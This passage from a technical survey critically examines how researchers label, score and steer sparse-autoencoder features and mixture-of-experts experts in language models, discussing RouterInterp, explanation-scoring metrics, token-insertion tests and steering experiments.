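Reconstruction and reinsertion tests don't use the labels given to features. Testing a label such as "French text" means checking whether it predicts where the feature is active in text that wasn't used to write the label. Nobody can do this by hand for 131,072 features, so researchers use language models both to write the labels and to test them.

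### Writing a description and scoring it

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that many later studies use or adapt. They applied it to dictionaries for two dense models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It has three steps:

1. The researchers run the model and its dictionary over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
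2. A language model called the explainer receives 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked. It writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. A second language model, the scorer, receives the description and some new passages, and predicts in which of them the feature is active.

An older method, simulation, asks the scorer how strongly the feature is active at every token and correlates its answers with the true strengths. Paulo and colleagues argue that this misses the main difficulty. A typical feature is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000, so a good description should above all separate active passages from inactive ones. They proposed two cheaper scores that measure this:

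- Detection: the scorer sees whole passages and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each.
- Fuzzing: the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

Fuzzing and detection scores can reveal different faults. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" only in texts about rivers, and the explainer describes it as "the word bank". The description will do well on fuzzing, because it picks out the right token in each active passage. It will do worse on detection if some of the inactive passages use "bank" in the financial sense.

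Descriptions also depend on which examples the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that the strongest examples lead to precise descriptions that miss weaker uses of the feature, while examples drawn evenly from all activation strengths can lead to descriptions too vague to be useful. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that descriptions of features in Llama 3.2 1B, a dense model, also tended to miss passages where the feature was only weakly active, although median accuracy was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing.

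A meaningful feature can still get a low score. One Gemma feature made the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description fit its inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6.

Studies also compute these scores differently. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which attributes most of the variation in explanation scores to choices in the pipeline, defines detection as the area under a curve, with 0.5 for guessing. Research on MoE experts mostly uses F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of accepted passages that really are active, with recall $R$, the share of active passages that the scorer accepts:

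$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The F1 from guessing depends on the share $\pi$ of passages in the test that are active. A scorer that always answers "active" has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, which is 0.67 if half the passages are active and 0.26 if 15% are. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore worse than always answering "active" in the first test and far better in the second.

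### Good scores without a good description

Some tests also reveal the answers through their format. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of the dense model GPT-2 small. The software had cut the active passages so that the token with the strongest activation was usually in the middle. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 (0.5 is chance). The language models that had taken the test averaged 0.838.

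Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them, and the rule's score falls to 0.880 if the marks on inactive passages were placed at random. The scorers also showed little sign of using the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few items where it gave the wrong answer. But if scorers can pass the test without the description, passing is poor evidence that the description is right.

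A simple control is to give the scorer another feature's description. Chen found that, on ordinary text cut at random points, one scorer's simulated strengths correlated with the true ones at 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

The same control on an MoE model gave a much less comfortable result. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, trained a standard MoE model and a dense model with 19 layers each. They asked a language model to describe individual coordinates of what the feed-forward layers add to the residual stream, and then to rate how well each description fitted new passages where the coordinate was strongly active. If $r$ is the rating for the right description and $q$ the rating for one borrowed from another coordinate in the same layer, their specificity score is

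$$\frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

The right descriptions scored 0.630 on the MoE model and 0.573 on the dense one, while borrowed descriptions scored 0.495 and 0.317. After correction for the borrowed scores, specificity was lower for the MoE model (0.268) than for the dense one (0.375), so the MoE model's higher raw score doesn't show that it is easier to interpret. Many descriptions of its coordinates were apparently so general that they fitted almost anything.

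### How RouterInterp explains an expert

Lasy and colleagues adapted the detection test to check whether a description of an expert predicts when the router selects it. Their method, RouterInterp, first finds the SAE features that influence the router's choice, then uses examples of those features to write the description. They tested it on the MoE models gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B.

To choose the features, they measure how far each expert is from the boundary between running and not running. If $h_i$ is expert $i$'s router score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts, the routing margin is

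$$m_i = h_i - \tau_i$$

The expert runs if the margin is positive. In the earlier example, the four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and two of them run. Expert 2's margin is $1.0 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Expert 3's is $0.5 - 1.0 = -0.5$.

A feature's contribution to the margin is approximately its strength $z_f$ times the rate at which the margin changes along its direction $d_f$:

$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f^{\top} \nabla_x m_i$$

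If a feature has strength 1.2 and each unit raises expert 2's margin over expert 3 by 0.6, the feature contributes 0.72 to that margin. Removing it would lower the margin from 0.5 to about −0.22, so expert 3 would run instead.

For each feature, the researchers average the positive contributions over tokens that the router sends to a given expert, then subtract the average over all other tokens. This favours features that matter specifically when that expert runs. They assign each feature to at most one expert and keep each expert's 45 highest-scoring features.

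The explainer, Claude Sonnet 5, then receives two sets of passages for every feature. The feature is active in both sets, but the token goes to the expert in one and elsewhere in the other. For instance, a feature for opening brackets might support an expert only when the bracket follows a function name, which the explainer can detect by comparing the two sets. It combines everything into one description, which may list several unrelated uses.

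The scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, receives each expert's description and 100 new passages. In 15 of the passages, at least one token goes to the expert, and the researchers highlight the tokens that do. In the other 85, no token goes to the expert, and they highlight random tokens. They match the number of highlights in the two groups so that the scorer can't tell the groups apart by counting. The scorer rates each passage's match to the description from 0 to 4, and a rating of 2 or more counts as "active".

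The table gives the average F1 over the layers tested.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Description from passages where the expert's output is largest | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| Description from passages with the highest router scores | 0.417 | not given |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

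RouterInterp did best at every layer of both models. The token lists, which formalise how earlier studies interpreted experts, did barely better than always answering "active".

An F1 of 0.49 still leaves many errors. For the gpt-oss-20b dictionaries with an L0 of 64, average precision was 0.47 and average recall was 0.64. With 15 active passages, that means about ten correct detections and eleven false alarms. Descriptions based on the highest router scores had recall of 0.81 but precision of only 0.30, because they were too broad. Descriptions based on frequent pairs of tokens were narrower, with precision of 0.39 and recall of 0.59.

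The scorer seems to apply the descriptions much as people do. On 150 passages from layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, it gave the same answer as a human rater 86% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. This supports the scorer's judgement of whether a passage fits a description, but not the choice of passages.

That choice makes the test less like real routing than the 15% suggests. Lasy and colleagues chose this share because each expert receives about 12.5% of tokens, but the scorer judges whole passages. If the router selected experts independently for each token, an expert would be absent from only $0.875^{32}$, or 1.4%, of 32-token passages. Routing depends on the text, so the true share is probably higher, but passages without the expert must still be unusual. The test leaves out the harder task of predicting which tokens within a passage go to the expert,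 even though the explainer's examples address it.

The experiment also has no control with shuffled descriptions. A router selected the highlighted tokens in active passages, while those in inactive passages were random, so the scorer might be able to tell the passages apart without the description. The experiment used the same test for all the written descriptions, so RouterInterp's lead over them is better evidence than the absolute scores.

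It is less clear that the lead comes from the dictionary. RouterInterp gives the explainer passages from up to 45 groups, while the competing methods rank passages by a single number, which tends to select similar ones. Paulo and colleagues found that a wider range of examples by itself produces broader descriptions. A control could group passages without a dictionary, for example by clustering the activations, and give the explainer the same number of groups.

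### One domain or many unrelated ones

Lasy and colleagues use the method to support their superposed specialisation hypothesis, which is that each expert handles many narrow kinds of input that have little to do with each other. The description of expert 2 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, for example, covers bruises and other injuries, code and formal notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Under the competing domain specialisation hypothesis, each expert handles one coherent area, such as medicine.

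They offer two reasons to expect this. The first is superposition, in which an expert can use the same neurons for bruises and diodes with little interference because text about one rarely mentions the other. The second is load balancing, which encourages the router to use all experts equally during training. If a training batch contains only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts. The second argument is weak for OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens must cover many topics, unless its training balanced the load over much smaller groups of tokens.

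The main evidence is the earlier count of groups among each expert's 20 most predictive features. The count averaged 10.8 for OLMoE at layer 15 and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b at layer 20. Both averages are between the one group that Lasy and colleagues expect for a single domain and the 16.6 groups for a random draw.

Both of these reference points are doubtful. Expecting a domain to fit in a single group is very strict. The researchers divided all the features into about 50 groups by the meaning of their descriptions, and with that many groups, medicine might well occupy several, for anatomy, drugs and diseases.

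The chance value assumes that all the groups are equally large:

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) = 16.6$$

Unequal group sizes would lower the number of groups expected by chance. If ten large groups held 80% of the features, 20 random features would fall into only 11.9 groups on average, close to what Lasy and colleagues observed. The experts would then show hardly any coherence, which would strengthen the case against each expert having a single domain. Drawing random sets of 20 features from the actual groups would show whether this is so.

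Feature splitting could inflate the count. Two of the features behind expert 2's description, "programming and scientific notation" and "structured context punctuation", are both active on symbols in code and formal documents, so they may be parts of one property whose descriptions fall into different groups. Vague descriptions could lower the count by grouping unrelated features. Because each feature can belong to only one expert, two experts that both handle medicine have to divide the medical features between them and fill their remaining places with other features.

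Grouping by meaning could also miss what the inputs have in common. For example, an expert that closes brackets may receive text about physics, law and programming, which seems to span three domains even though all of it requires the same operation. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens by content or by the processing they need.

Lasy and colleagues studied expert specialization without using a dictionary. They ran gpt-oss-20b on about ten million tokens from 16 collections, such as scientific papers, medical abstracts and code, and compared each collection's share of an expert's tokens with its share of all tokens. A few experts processed far more tokens from one collection than its overall share would predict, but for most expert-collection pairs the two shares were similar. This is evidence against experts specializing in such broad areas, but not against their specializing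 in domains that cut across the collections.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found clearer preferences by starting from neurons. Experts with unusually many neurons specific to a domain also received more of that domain's tokens. As a group, these experts' share of the tokens was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for their own domain than for others, although they served several domains. A literature review in *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports that early multilingual models had experts that favoured particular languages, while routing in recent general-purpose models follows human topics only weakly. These results make it unlikely that experts generally serve a single domain, but they don't show that an expert's inputs are unrelated.

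### When the dictionary reconstructs badly

Lasy and colleagues conclude that RouterInterp depends on the quality of the dictionary. To check this, they compared classifiers that predict expert selection from active features with classifiers that use the same number of residual-stream coordinates. (They call these coordinates neurons, but the coordinates are not the neurons inside experts.) The table shows the results for gpt-oss-20b with 128 active features or coordinates. Its last two columns give explanation scores for RouterInterp and for descriptions that use no dictionary and are based on the highest router scores.

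| Layer | FVU | Routing F1, features | Routing F1, coordinates | RouterInterp | No dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.519 | 0.531 | 0.415 |
| 8 | 0.077 | 0.702 | 0.638 | 0.509 | 0.475 |
| 12 | 0.137 | 0.730 | 0.586 | 0.456 | 0.345 |
| 16 | 0.191 | 0.439 | 0.559 | 0.516 | 0.425 |
| 20 | 0.117 | 0.789 | 0.630 | 0.448 | 0.425 |

At layer 16, the dictionary has its highest FVU and its features predict routing worst. This is also the only layer where the coordinates predict routing better than the features do. With an L0 of 64, the FVU is 0.232 and the gap is even larger, at 0.297 for features against 0.524 for coordinates. Both classifiers start from the same vector, so the vector contains information about routing that the dictionary does not preserve.

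The conclusion depends mostly on one layer. In the other layers, the link between reconstruction and routing is weak. Layer 4, for example, has by far the lowest FVU, but its features give the second-worst prediction of routing.

The explanation scores don't closely follow the dictionary's quality. Layer 16 has the second-highest score for RouterInterp, even though its dictionary is the worst of the five. Layer 20 has the lowest score, although its features predict routing best. Using the dictionary there raises the score by only 0.023. The results for OLMoE are similar. Its FVU rises from 0.007 at layer 3 to 0.218 at layer 15, while explanation scores stay between 0.58 and 0.63.

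Lasy and colleagues suggest that using language models to write and score the descriptions hides the effect of the dictionary's quality. If so, a good explanation score doesn't guarantee a good dictionary. At layer 16, a user who looked only at the explanation score would not know that the features had lost much of the information about routing.

### Labelling experts without a dictionary

Herbst and colleagues found that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers. Based on this, they argue that whole experts are coherent enough to label directly, which avoids the work of training a dictionary and any errors it would introduce.

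Since selection alone doesn't show that an expert contributed much, they rank passages by the largest contribution that the expert makes to the residual stream at any token:

$$\max_x\; g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$$

The test uses the 40 highest-ranking passages for each expert, selected from two million tokens of text. The explainer receives 20 of these passages, along with the words that the expert's output most promotes. The scorer receives ten of the remaining 20, plus ten passages on which other experts in the same layer were active. Gemini 3 Flash Preview is both the explainer and the scorer.

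Herbst and colleagues labelled all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8. They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as completing the names of chemicals or the jargon of role-playing games.

When Lasy and colleagues used this method in their own test, it scored only 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE. Part of the difference comes from the share of passages that are active. Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of active passages and 10% of inactive ones. With ten of each, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. With 15 active passages and 85 inactive ones, it accepts 13.5 active and 8.5 inactive passages on average. Precision falls to 0.61 and F1 to 0.73, though the label and the scorer's ability haven't changed.

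RouterInterp's average precision and recall on gpt-oss-20b imply that the scorer accepted about 13% of inactive passages. In a balanced test, these rates would give an F1 of about 0.72 instead of 0.49. The F1 estimate is approximate because F1 varies between experts.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of test passages. An OLMoE expert receives one token in eight on average, or about 250,000 of the two million tokens. Herbst and colleagues test each label on passages drawn from the 40 where the expert contributes most. Lasy and colleagues test it on passages where the router selects the expert, however small its contribution. They also tell their scorer to be stricter. In their test, 19% of the labels for OLMoE experts scored exactly zero because they were too narrow.

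The label for one expert at layer 15 of OLMoE fits what the expert does when its contribution is large, but would be a poor guide to when the expert runs. The label, which is about closing brackets and formatting in LaTeX, scored a perfect 1.0. Herbst and colleagues also sorted tokens into 5,000 groups and measured how far the expert's tokens departed from the layer's average mix, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure was only 0.065 for the tokens that the expert received, which means that the router sends it a broad mix, but 0.349 for the tokens that its output promoted.

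The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Experts can receive varied inputs, as Lasy and colleagues claim, and still have a recognisable effect where they contribute most. But neither result shows that an expert has only one task, since the top 40 passages provide little evidence about its effect on the other tokens it receives.

Labels can also fail on the strongest passages. One expert at layer 11 of OLMoE completes many partly written words and web addresses, but "i.e." appeared in 11 of the explainer's 20 passages, and the label described only abbreviations. Every passage the scorer accepted was active, but it found only 30% of the active passages. In most of the failures Herbst and colleagues examined, the label was similarly too narrow.

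Herbst and colleagues tried to go beyond correlation by testing 30 OLMoE experts on sentences written to fit their labels. For each sentence, they estimated how much every expert in the layer contributed directly to a target word. In most cases, the expert the sentence was written for ranked among the top eight. But only eight experts run on each token, so a top-eight rank shows little more than that the router selected the expert. Only a first-place rank is much evidence of the expert's effect. On sentences written for other experts, the tested expert did not run in 80% of cases, which is also unremarkable because an average OLMoE expert is idle on 87.5% of tokens. They call the experiment causal, but they estimated contributions without removing any expert.

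### Models built to be readable

Some researchers change the architecture so that the model's own units are easier to label. According to Mankash and colleagues, MONET builds a form of sparse dictionary learning into MoE training, and MoE-X encourages sparse, interpretable neurons within each expert. Lasy and colleagues object that MoE-X needs more experts than leading open MoE models typically have.

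Mankash and colleagues propose a third design, the Mixture of Wide Experts. In a standard MoE layer, every expert can write to all coordinates of the residual stream, so different experts' outputs overlap. In this design, each expert reads the whole stream but writes only to its own coordinate. Their final model has 768 experts per layer, one for each of the 768 coordinates, and runs 38 of them on each token.

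The new design's coordinates had a specificity of 0.523, compared with 0.268 for the standard MoE model and 0.375 for the dense one. When the researchers randomly rotated the coordinate axes as a control, specificity fell to 0.384 for the new design but stayed about the same for the standard MoE model, at 0.289. So the standard model's coordinates were no easier to describe than arbitrary directions. This is compatible with the findings of Herbst and colleagues, who examined neurons inside the experts, before the experts write to the shared stream.

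The readable design predicts text clearly less well than the standard MoE model, with a loss of 2.417 nats compared with 2.220. It does slightly better than the dense model, whose loss was 2.452. On a typical token, it gives the correct answer about 18% less probability than the standard MoE model does. The comparison somewhat favours the standard model, which has a third more parameters and uses 3% more computation per token.

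A dictionary trained on the dense model's feed-forward outputs reached a specificity of 0.489, close to the new design's 0.523 without a dictionary. With a dictionary, the new design reached 0.556. Mankash and colleagues didn't train a dictionary on the standard MoE model, which scored 0.268 without one, so their results don't show how much a dictionary would improve that score. They also scored only one trained model of each type.

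## Attempts to falsify and intervene on single features

Explanation scores test a label written for an already chosen feature. Many studies instead start with a property, such as step-by-step reasoning, and search the dictionary for a feature that tracks it. The search can easily return a feature that responds to a word that often accompanies the property.

### How researchers pick a feature

The usual method is contrastive. A researcher runs the model on texts with the property and on texts without it, reduces each feature's activity in a text to one number, and keeps the features whose averages differ most between the two collections. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took each feature's highest strength at any token in the text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages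 divided by the pooled standard deviation $s$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}}{s}$$

Suppose that the word "wait" appears in half of all reasoning passages and 2% of ordinary ones, and that 30% of reasoning passages and 1% of ordinary ones revise an earlier plan. A feature that detects the word perfectly, always at strength 1, has a $d$ of 1.31, while one that detects revised plans in the same way has a $d$ of 0.87. The word detector ranks higher because $d$ measures only how well a feature separates reasoning passages from ordinary ones.

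Topic and style can also separate reasoning from ordinary text. Ma and colleagues compared ordinary text with two reasoning datasets, one of mathematics problems and one of general questions. Across six layers of two models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for one dataset were also in the top 100 for the other. The lists should overlap much more if they consisted mainly of features for reasoning in general.

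Closer comparisons remove some of these differences. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) looked for features behind the stock philosophical vocabulary that small chat models use when asked what fascinates them. They compared answers containing that vocabulary with recipes and car-repair instructions, and also with answers to the same questions that lacked it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) searched for features of the personas a model adopts. They reworded the instructions, for example from "You are" to "Respond as", and dropped features that mostly stopped activating.

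### Why a dictionary may favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect cue features. They write the activation during reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that recurs in reasoning text, such as "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, with mean zero and equal variance along $k-1$ directions perpendicular to the cue. The dictionary contains all of these directions, so it could reconstruct $h$ perfectly if it could use them freely.

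As in the earlier crosscoder example, an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ lowers every strength by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if it is smaller. Let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, with 100 directions for the varying part. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length. Each of the other directions typically has a strength of only 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, and about 1% of their total squared length survives. In general, the expected squared length that survives from the varying part is at most

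$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

so it shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

The result is weaker for TopK, which is closer to the rules used in the public MoE dictionaries. With $K$ active features, the surviving share is at most $\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$. For 50 active features and 500 directions, this bound is greater than 1, so it doesn't limit the share. Calculating the share directly gives about 44%.

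The model also assumes that $g$ averages zero, so pieces of reasoning have no direction in common except the cue. Under that assumption, no single direction could track reasoning even without a sparsity penalty. The theory therefore explains how a cue could crowd out reasoning, but it can't show that real models lack a direction for reasoning. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

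### Inserting the words without the reasoning

If a feature tracks reasoning, adding a few of its favourite words to ordinary text shouldn't activate it much. Ma and colleagues tested this on the top 100 candidates in each configuration, meaning a combination of model, layer, reasoning collection and ranking method:

1. They found the tokens, pairs and triples of tokens on which the feature was most active in reasoning text.
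2. They inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of ordinary text. Some variants put three tokens at the start, spread them through the passage or replaced existing words with them. Others inserted two pairs, one triple, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them.
3. They compared the feature's activity in 500 altered passages and 500 unaltered ones, and classified the feature by whichever of the eight variants had the largest effect.

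They called a feature token-driven if $d$ was at least 0.8, partially token-driven if it was at least 0.5 but below 0.8, and weakly token-driven if it was at least 0.2 but below 0.5. They called it context-dependent if $d$ was below 0.2 or the effect wasn't statistically significant.

In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates were at least weakly token-driven. Across all 22 configurations, including six on additional models and two with other ranking methods, the range was about 43% to 96%.

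None of the six models is an MoE model. They are Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B. Despite its name, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a dense Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs.

The headline range includes many small effects, and only 23% to 66% of the candidates in the main configurations reached the threshold for a large one. At a $d$ of 0.2, a feature's activations on the altered and unaltered passages overlap almost completely. Even a feature that detects reasoning might respond that much, since a word like "therefore" is some evidence of reasoning. Chance is a lesser concern because, with 500 passages on each side, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so an effect of 0.2 would rarely arise by luck, even as the best of eight attempts.

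The comparison with unaltered passages doesn't rule out that inserting unrelated words would also change a feature's activity. For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 on the mathematics collection, inserting tokens at the start was the most effective variant for 70% of features. Extreme activations are common at the start of a text, so a control with unrelated words would be especially useful there.

In that configuration, insertion raised the candidates' average activity from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text, so a few strong responses account for much of the match in averages.

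The effect also varies by model. The average $d$ was between 0.5 and 1.5 for the Gemma 3 models but below 0.3 for the Gemma 2 models. We therefore can't infer from these results what share of candidates would be token-driven in an MoE model. The test takes about an hour per configuration on one GPU for models of this size.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Context-dependent features might still respond to a style of writing. To check this, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what pattern a feature detects and write two kinds of counterexample. Text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text. A paraphrase of a reasoning passage counted as a false negative if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind per round,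 and stopped once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

The researchers examined 248 context-dependent features in the main configurations this way and judged none to be a genuine reasoning feature. They found none in the other configurations either. One candidate was active on a first-person solution to an arithmetic problem about stickers, but not on an impersonal solution to the same problem. It was also active on a first-person account of restocking an office break room "effectively" and "thoroughly".

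That example is convincing because the paraphrase keeps the subtraction, but others are less convincing. One original passage describes someone working out which areas of AI have seen the most activity, while its paraphrase just states that generative AI is advancing rapidly. This loses the reasoning, so a reasoning feature should be inactive on the paraphrase. Some of the false positives are also debatable. Working out the order in which to iron the parts of a shirt is planning of a sort, even though Ma and colleagues count it as non-reasoning.

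The procedure is also very demanding, because with up to 50 attempts of each kind, a capable model could probably find three failures for almost any imperfect detector. Running it on a feature with a simple, well-established meaning would show whether anything can pass, but Ma and colleagues report no such check. Their results are good evidence that contrastive selection doesn't establish that a feature tracks reasoning. As they point out, reasoning information could still be spread over many features.

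### Changing a feature inside the model

Inserting words changes the model's input. To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers change the feature itself and observe the output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes one method, which fixes the feature's strength at a chosen value during the run. Setting it to zero is called ablation, and setting it high is a form of steering. Another common method adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation:

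$$x' = x + c\,d_f$$

In the hand-worked token from the first section, the activation was $(1.5, 0.3, 0.5)$, and feature 1 had strength 1.2 and direction $(1, 0, 0)$. Subtracting the feature's contribution from the activation leaves $(0.3, 0.3, 0.5)$. Zeroing the feature and passing on the edited reconstruction gives $(0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$. The second coordinate also changes because the reconstruction didn't fully capture it. An experiment that passes on edited reconstructions should therefore compare its output with that of the unedited reconstruction. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) separates the effect of changing a feature from the effect of reconstruction error. It also compares interventions that shift the model's output distribution equally, so that a feature doesn't seem better just because the intervention on it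 was stronger.

Steering a feature can have different effects at different strengths, so an experiment at a single strength can miss some of them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a feature of the dense model Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest examples were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At a strength of $c = 500$, the model instead wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of the answers were fully coherent. At $c = 1{,}000$, none of the answers contained a disclaimer. That strength is large, since the activations of the tokens the model generates have an average length of only about 840.

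Strong steering also damages the text. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), stronger steering produced more of the intended type of question but lowered the score for fluency and format. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of token positions steered. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common checks for loops and abnormal length detected no degeneration even where word variety had fallen to a third of normal.

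In a small steering test on Gemma-3-12B, Ma and colleagues amplified each of the top three candidate reasoning features at twice its highest strength on reasoning text. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many questions. The drops therefore don't show that the model uses these features to reason.

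Danilov and colleagues kept a feature only if steering it had a consistent effect, as judged by a language model, on at least 10 of 12 outputs in two or more groups of prompts. Steering along a random direction of the same length can also change the output, so passing such a test is weak evidence about a feature unless random directions usually fail it.

Some effects of an intervention depend on its direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three related features of Qwen3-1.7B at once and compared this with random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. Suppressing the features reduced 7 of 72 outputs to placeholder text, while random directions did so in 6 of 2,400. But the random directions still lowered the variety of words by about a third.

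In the same experiment, suppressing any one of the three features left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but suppressing all three left sentences with the content missing. If ablating a single feature has no visible effect, the model may therefore still use that feature, because other features may compensate for its loss.

Detecting a concept and producing it are different roles for a feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) compared these roles in Gemma 2 models, which are dense. Features whose activity matched a concept in the input were often poor at steering towards it, while features with a matching effect on the output steered well. A steering test therefore neither confirms nor refutes a label that describes inputs. For example, amplifying a "wait" feature could make a model write "wait" more often and then recheck its work, even if the feature represents only the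 word.

### Steering DeepSeek R1

Far less evidence is available for MoE models. In Goodfire's first experiments on DeepSeek R1, steering failed when it began at the start of the written reasoning and worked only when it began after the model's stock "Okay, so…" opening. With other models, the company usually steers from the first token of the response.

Goodfire hypothesizes that such openings were so common in training that R1 treats them as part of the prompt. In support, it reports that the mix of active features shifts strongly when the opening gives way to reasoning, and again at the final answer. This is only a correlation, and the unusually strong activations near the end of the opening suggest that steering those tokens may instead disrupt something that later tokens rely on. Either way, a researcher who steered from the first token could wrongly conclude that the feature has no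 effect.

The second finding is that when Goodfire steered some features too strongly, R1 first went back to its original behaviour and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. In its two examples, Goodfire amplified a division feature while R1 answered "What is 1024 times 2?" and an "answer quickly" feature while R1 answered a question about the meaning of life. Both apparently worked at strengths of about 5 to 7 on a scale up to 10, so a test only at 9 might have missed the effect.

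Goodfire suggests that R1 detects when its activations are badly disturbed and corrects itself, as it does when a line of reasoning fails. Goodfire says it hasn't studied either effect systematically, and it reports no success rates or comparisons with random directions.

Changes in expert selection are another possible cause. If expert $i$ has row $w_i$ in the router's matrix, adding $c\,d_f$ to the router's input changes that expert's score by

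$$c\,(w_i \cdot d_f)$$

Ignoring normalisation, this is the same amount at every token, so steering favours the same experts throughout the text. As the strength grows, the model may switch to experts that handle the text quite differently. Goodfire doesn't report which experts ran. Repeating the experiment with the original experts held fixed, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues did in their replacement experiments, would show how much of the effect comes from routing. (The Qwen team also gives steering examples, but as demonstrations of usefulness.)

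### From tokens to passages

A dictionary gives a feature's strength at each token, but people usually want to know whether a whole passage has some property. Suppose a feature is wrongly active on one token in 1,000, and a passage counts as positive if the feature is active on any of its tokens. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a 500-token passage is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} = 0.39$$

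A detector that is right on 99.9% of tokens therefore raises a false alarm on 39% of such passages. Lowering that rate to 5% would require no more than about one error per 9,750 tokens.

Real errors tend to cluster, since a feature that wrongly responds to a word responds each time the word is repeated. If the same number of errors came in groups of five within a passage, the false-alarm rate would be about 10%. Researchers need to measure the false-alarm rate on whole passages, because the token error rate alone doesn't determine it.

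The "any token" rule is a version of maximum pooling, which scores a passage by the feature's highest strength on any token. Alternatives include averaging the strength over all tokens and using only the last token. The table applies the three rules to invented 500-token passages.

| Passage | Maximum | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mistaken token at strength 10 | 10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Property throughout: 100 tokens at strength 2, including the last | 2 | 0.40 | 2 |
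| Property in one early sentence: five tokens at strength 4 | 4 | 0.04 | 0 |

The maximum ranks the mistaken passage highest. The mean ranks the passages correctly, but the third passage scores only slightly above the mistaken one and would score even lower in a longer text. The last token avoids the mistake here but misses the third passage completely.

Last-token pooling relies on attention having carried the relevant information to the end of the passage. This seems to happen more in later layers. At the newline just before Gemma-3-4B-IT's response, Danilov and colleagues found 18 features that passed all their filters at layer 9, 83 at layer 17 and 90 at layer 22. However, activations at the last position may also reflect the fixed wording of the prompt, so the researchers reworded the instructions.

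The choice between maximum and mean also affects contrastive selection. Ma and colleagues took the maximum, which reduced the influence of passage length but meant that a single cue word could give a passage a high score. Selecting by the mean would favour features active throughout the text, which might include features for its topic or style.

### Dictionaries trained on passages

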